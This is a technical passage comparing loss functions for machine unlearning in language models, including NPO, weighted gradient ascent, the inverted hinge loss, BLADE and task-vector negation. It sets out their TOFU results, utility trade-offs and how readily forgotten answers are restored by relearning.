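The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), has almost the same form as the NPO loss. Because 1/(1 − p) equals 1 + p/(1 − p), the unlikelihood loss equals log(1 + odds), where the odds are p/(1 − p). At β = 1, the NPO loss is 2 log(1 + r). The unlikelihood loss weights the gradient-ascent step by the odds.

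The replacement matters most for text that was already improbable. If "hate" has a probability of 0.01 before training, unlikelihood gives it a weight of about 0.01, while NPO gives it a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks only as the probability falls below its original level. NPO can therefore make a rare insult even rarer. But its first steps on a hand-written insult are gradient ascent on improbable text, where the squeezing effect is strongest.

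NPO also gives every token in an answer the same weight, based on the probability of the whole answer, whereas unlikelihood weights each token separately. If each token of a 50-token answer has lost half its probability, the whole answer is about 10^15 times less probable than before. The weight is then effectively zero at a β of 1 and only 0.06 at a β of 0.1. A single token that becomes extremely improbable can likewise reduce the weight on all the others to almost zero. The best β therefore depends on the length of the answers.

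Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on Llama 2 7B. When they removed two authors, its forget quality was nearly perfect. When they removed 20, NPO with ordinary training on the retain set was the only method that passed the 0.05 threshold while keeping most of the model's utility. Forget quality also rose as they increased the weight of this retain term from 0 to 2, then fell as they increased it to 5. They suggest that the retain term preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the answers resemble a retrained model's. With heavier retain terms, they passed the threshold even when removing 50% and 90% of the authors.

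These results are probably optimistic, because the main comparison shows each method at the point in training where its forget quality was highest. A developer without a retrained model could not identify that point. Later tests were less favourable. When Yin and colleagues tested removing 20 authors from a Llama model with 1 billion weights, neither NPO nor any of seven variants passed the threshold. NPO delays the damage of gradient ascent but does not always prevent it. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025), NPO lowered utility from 0.76 to 0.11 while removing ten authors.

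### Weighting each token

Wang, Zhou and colleagues propose weighted gradient ascent, which returns to separate weights for each token. It multiplies the gradient-ascent step for a token of probability p by p^α. When α = 1, the step is p × ∇log p, which for a single token is the exact gradient of the expected risk that He and Glass derived and then simplified.

In practice, the researchers set α to 5 or 7, which makes the push fade much faster. The table compares how hard each method pushes down the logit of an unwanted token that had a probability of 0.9 before unlearning. For NPO, the comparison assumes that this token is the whole answer. The last column, for the inverted hinge loss, assumes that the next most probable token has half of the remaining probability.

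| Probability now | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | NPO, β = 1 | Weighted ascent, α = 5 | Inverted hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.016 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.00001 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | under 0.000001 | 0.015 |

Weighted ascent acts almost entirely on tokens to which the model assigns a probability close to 1. This suits TOFU, where the model has just memorized the answers, but it would have very little effect on an insult that a chatbot produces one time in ten.

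The next table shows results for removing 20 authors from Llama 2 7B, all with a KL term. The extraction score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of an answer the model still stores. Token-wise NPO applies NPO's weight to each token separately.

| Method | Extraction, retained authors | Extraction, removed authors | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.635 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
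| NPO | 0.130 | 0.139 | 0.506 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.453 | 0.019 | 0.638 |
| Weighted ascent | 0.664 | 0.029 | 0.624 |

Both methods that weight each token removed more of the unwanted answers than NPO did and kept far more of the other answers. However, NPO came closer to a retrained model on forget quality, although all three failed by a wide margin.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue that weighted ascent helps because it acts as a form of early stopping. They add that even plain gradient ascent can do more good than harm if the developer controls how far it goes. Earlier work by He and Glass controlled this with a probability threshold.

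The unlearning literature seems to contain no direct test of the original unlikelihood loss, although researchers in the field know of it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the paper by Welleck and colleagues. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) cites CRINGE and treats NPO and weighted ascent as two ways of reweighting gradient ascent, a description that also fits unlikelihood. The nearest evidence is the success of weighted ascent, but weighted ascent uses a much larger α, so it is a poor guide to how unlikelihood would perform. On TOFU, unlikelihood would push far harder in the first steps, and that push would take much longer to fade.

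### Replacing or blurring the unwanted token

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, object that gradient ascent raises the logits of all other tokens, most of which make no sense in context. Their inverted hinge loss favours one replacement:

loss = 1 + p − p*

Here p is the probability of the unwanted token and p* that of the most probable alternative. Differentiating the loss gives a downward push of p × (1 − p + p*) on the unwanted token's logit and an upward push of p* × (1 + p − p*) on the alternative's. The downward push fades as p falls, as it does in unlikelihood training, but even when p is near zero, the upward push continues to raise the alternative's probability until it approaches 1.

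CRINGE also promotes a plausible substitute, but it picks one at random from the top five, and its effect fades once the substitute is much more probable than the unwanted token. The inverted hinge loss promotes the most probable alternative. For a phone number, that is likely to be another digit, which is a good replacement, but for an insult it may be another insult. In the earlier example, where "stupid" had a probability of 0.6, "ugly" 0.3 and "kind" 0.1, one step on the inverted hinge loss raises the logit of "ugly" by 0.39 and that of "kind" by only 0.03.

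Cha and colleagues found that training with the loss took many updates when they used ordinary LoRA. They therefore initialized the LoRA matrices from the parts of the model that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. On a GPT-Neo model with 125 million weights, using the loss with this initialization worked about as well as training all the weights.

The loss in *BLADE* has no replacement token at all. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, which is largest when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely:

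loss at each position = max(0, τ × log V − entropy)

The developer sets τ between 0 and 1. Training raises the entropy until it reaches the fraction τ of its maximum, and then the gradient is exactly zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a τ of 0.5, for example, training would stop when the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 224 equally likely tokens. This rule is closer to the stopping threshold of He and Glass than to unlikelihood training, which slows down but doesn't stop.

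Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combine utility and two measures of how little the model reveals about the removed authors into one score. With 1 billion weights, *BLADE* scored at least 0.800 at all three sizes of forget set, compared with 0.690 to 0.797 for PDU, the strongest rival. With 3 billion weights, PDU was slightly ahead on the two larger forget sets. A model can raise its score by revealing less than one that never learned the answers. With two authors removed, a retrained model scores only 0.655, well below *BLADE*. The score also leaves out the fluency of replies about the removed authors, which a target of high uncertainty would damage most.

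### Choosing which words to penalise

Most of these methods penalise every token of an unwanted answer, including function words such as "the" and "was". Zhou and colleagues first divide the answer into unwanted words, which carry the private information, and general words. They either ask ChatGPT to do this or have a small language model guess each word from the rest of the answer. A word that the model guesses correctly counts as general, since anyone could have supplied it. They add that even exempting function words alone would help to preserve utility. That exemption is very close to He and Glass's frequent word avoiding, which is based on word counts.

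Zhou and colleagues exempted the general words by applying NPO only to the unwanted ones, but utility still fell by 74% and the model became worse at predicting the general words. Utility fell much more slowly once the researchers added ordinary training on the general words. He and Glass never trained on the exempt words of a malicious sentence and relied on their normal data to maintain the model's ability to predict those words.

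The researchers also replaced NPO with a loss that lowers the logits of unwanted tokens relative to the original model. They argue that training can reduce a probability-based loss by raising other tokens' logits, which distorts the model. But training can also reduce a logit-based loss by lowering every logit by the same amount, which changes no probabilities. The full method kept most of the model's utility and matched NPO on forget quality.

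The guessing method targets unpredictable words, so it suits names and dates better than insults. A small language model might easily guess "hate" in "i hate you", and the method would then treat the word as general and protect it.

### Supplying another answer

*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs each forget example with several normal ones to give the model alternative outputs to learn. For TOFU, these are the most similar examples from the retain set, or "I don't know" if none is similar enough. For other data, GPT-4o-mini generates related text without the unwanted content.

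A number r, the smoothing rate, sets the balance. With K examples in a group, one of them unwanted, the weights are

unwanted example: −(1 − r × (K − 1)/K)

each normal example: −r/K

Examples with a negative weight are trained by gradient ascent, and those with a positive weight are trained normally. When r is 0, the method is plain gradient ascent. With one normal example and an r of −4, the unwanted example has a weight of −3 and the normal one has a weight of +2, so the model learns the normal text while unlearning the unwanted text more strongly. When r is positive, training lowers the probability of the normal text too.

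Pang and colleagues tested unlearning of two authors on three models. On OPT-2.7B, forget quality rose from 0.054 with plain gradient ascent to 0.405 at an r of −4, while utility fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.475. On Phi-1.5, forget quality rose from 0.054 to 0.097. This gain is tiny, because a test with so few questions can produce only a limited set of p-values, and these two appear to be neighbours. On Llama 2 7B, none of the nine rates they tried raised forget quality above 0.007. They report the best of several rates for each model, which favours their method.

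Earlier work also trained on other text alongside the unwanted text. He and Glass used human replies when they discouraged dull ones, and Yao and colleagues used mismatched replies. The main novelty here is the search for normal text that resembles the unwanted text.

### Memorising first

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, avoid ascent on the forget set altogether. Their method, which they also call "memorize to forget", has two steps. First, they train the model to learn the forget set even better, by ordinary gradient descent, with a KL term that keeps its behaviour on the retain set unchanged. Then they move the original weights in the opposite direction:

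new weights = original weights + α × (original weights − memorising weights)

If memorising moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and α is 4, unlearning sets it to 0.38. This method negates a task vector, as Ilharco and colleagues did against toxicity in 2022, but adds a retain term and uses a larger scaling factor. The dialogue papers of 2019 all lower the probability of bad replies directly and contain nothing comparable.

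The first step has a natural stopping point because it uses gradient descent on a loss that cannot fall below zero. The developer can then try several values of α without more training. On Llama 2 7B, forget quality on TOFU rose from 0.015 at α = 0.5 to 0.063 at α = 4, then fell to 0.032 at α = 8. A plain task vector scored 0.007 and gradient ascent scored 0.014. Utility at α = 4 was 0.650, slightly above the original model's 0.635.

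Huang and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that the descent step does not make the model collapse. The proof does not cover the second step, which moves the weights to a point never reached in training. For that step, they rely on the network behaving almost linearly near its original weights. The fall in forget quality at an α of 8 may mean that this approximation is failing. Even the successful result was only just above the 0.05 threshold.

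### Stability and relearning

A forget gradient that fades during training protects the model, but it may also leave the unwanted knowledge easy to restore. Shankar and colleagues warn that when NPO appears to succeed, it may only have redistributed probability. Yin and colleagues object that once the forget gradient fades, the retain term dominates the updates, and text in the retain set often resembles text in the forget set. On TOFU, about 44% of the two-word sequences in the questions and answers about removed authors also occur in those about the other authors.

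To test this, they measured the margin of each forgotten answer, which is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of the most likely other token, at the position where the model is least certain. They compared 14 unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama 3. In 41 of the 42 cases, the exception being a model that had collapsed, the margin stayed above that of a model retrained without the answer, so the correct answer was still closer to being the model's first choice than if the model had never been trained on it.

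They then trained each unlearned model on 20 of the forgotten examples and tested it on the rest. The table shows some of the results for models with 1 billion weights. ROUGE-L measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, so a higher score means more of the forgotten text came back. UNDIAL and JensUn train a model towards chosen target probabilities, and SimNPO is NPO without a reference model.

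| Method | Does the push fade? | ROUGE-L after relearning | Utility before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | No | 0.429 | 0.470 |
| RMU | No | 0.471 | 0.571 |
| PDU | No | 0.428 | 0.000 |
| UNDIAL | No | 0.381 | 0.574 |
| NPO | Yes | 0.348 | 0.300 |
| SimNPO | Yes | 0.458 | 0.594 |
| JensUn | Yes | 0.447 | 0.582 |

These figures do not support the idea that fading is the main problem. NPO recovered less than any of the four methods whose push does not fade. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not depend on fading, which they describe as one mechanism among others. For the methods without fading, they assume that the retain term keeps the margin up.

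Some of NPO's advantage may come from general damage to the model, since a model that has lost more of its other abilities may be harder to retrain. Of the eight methods in the NPO family, the five with a utility between 0.30 and 0.34 had ROUGE-L scores of 0.34 to 0.37 after relearning. The other three, with a utility of 0.50 or more, scored between 0.41 and 0.58.

The scores also need to be compared with a baseline, because answers in TOFU follow similar patterns and even a model that has never read about an author gets some words right. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report a ROUGE-L of 0.414 for a model of the same size retrained without data on two authors. The average after relearning in the 14-method comparison was 0.41. The two studies used different forget sets, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a score of that size could come largely from relearning the usual form of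 an answer. Scores kept rising towards the original model's level as the researchers added more examples, which is stronger evidence of recovered knowledge.

Their own remedy, margin calibration, runs briefly after any other unlearning method. It pushes each forgotten token's margin down towards that of a retrained model. The strength of the push depends on the gap between the two margins, not on the token's probability. A KL term on unrelated instructions limits the damage. Average ROUGE-L after relearning fell from 0.41 to 0.18, and all 14 methods improved. But average utility, measured the same way before and after, fell from 0.27 to 0.11. RMU became one of the hardest to restore, at 0.029, but its utility fell to zero. Part of the utility loss seems specific to TOFU, since most models' MMLU scores changed by at most 0.03 at the two larger sizes.

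Toufikuzzaman and colleagues criticise NPO for the opposite reason: its push never quite reaches zero, so it continues to disturb what the model should keep. In their stress tests, which cover larger forget sets and four successive rounds of unlearning, *BLADE* stayed stable while the strongest rival collapsed. Unlike relearning tests, these measure how well a model withstands unlearning rather than how long the unlearning lasts.

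He and Glass dealt with a milder form of the problem, in which their own training on film dialogue could make malicious sentences probable again. They repeated the search on each pass so that they could penalise those sentences again. This works while the developer controls the training, but it doesn't protect a model that someone else can retrain.
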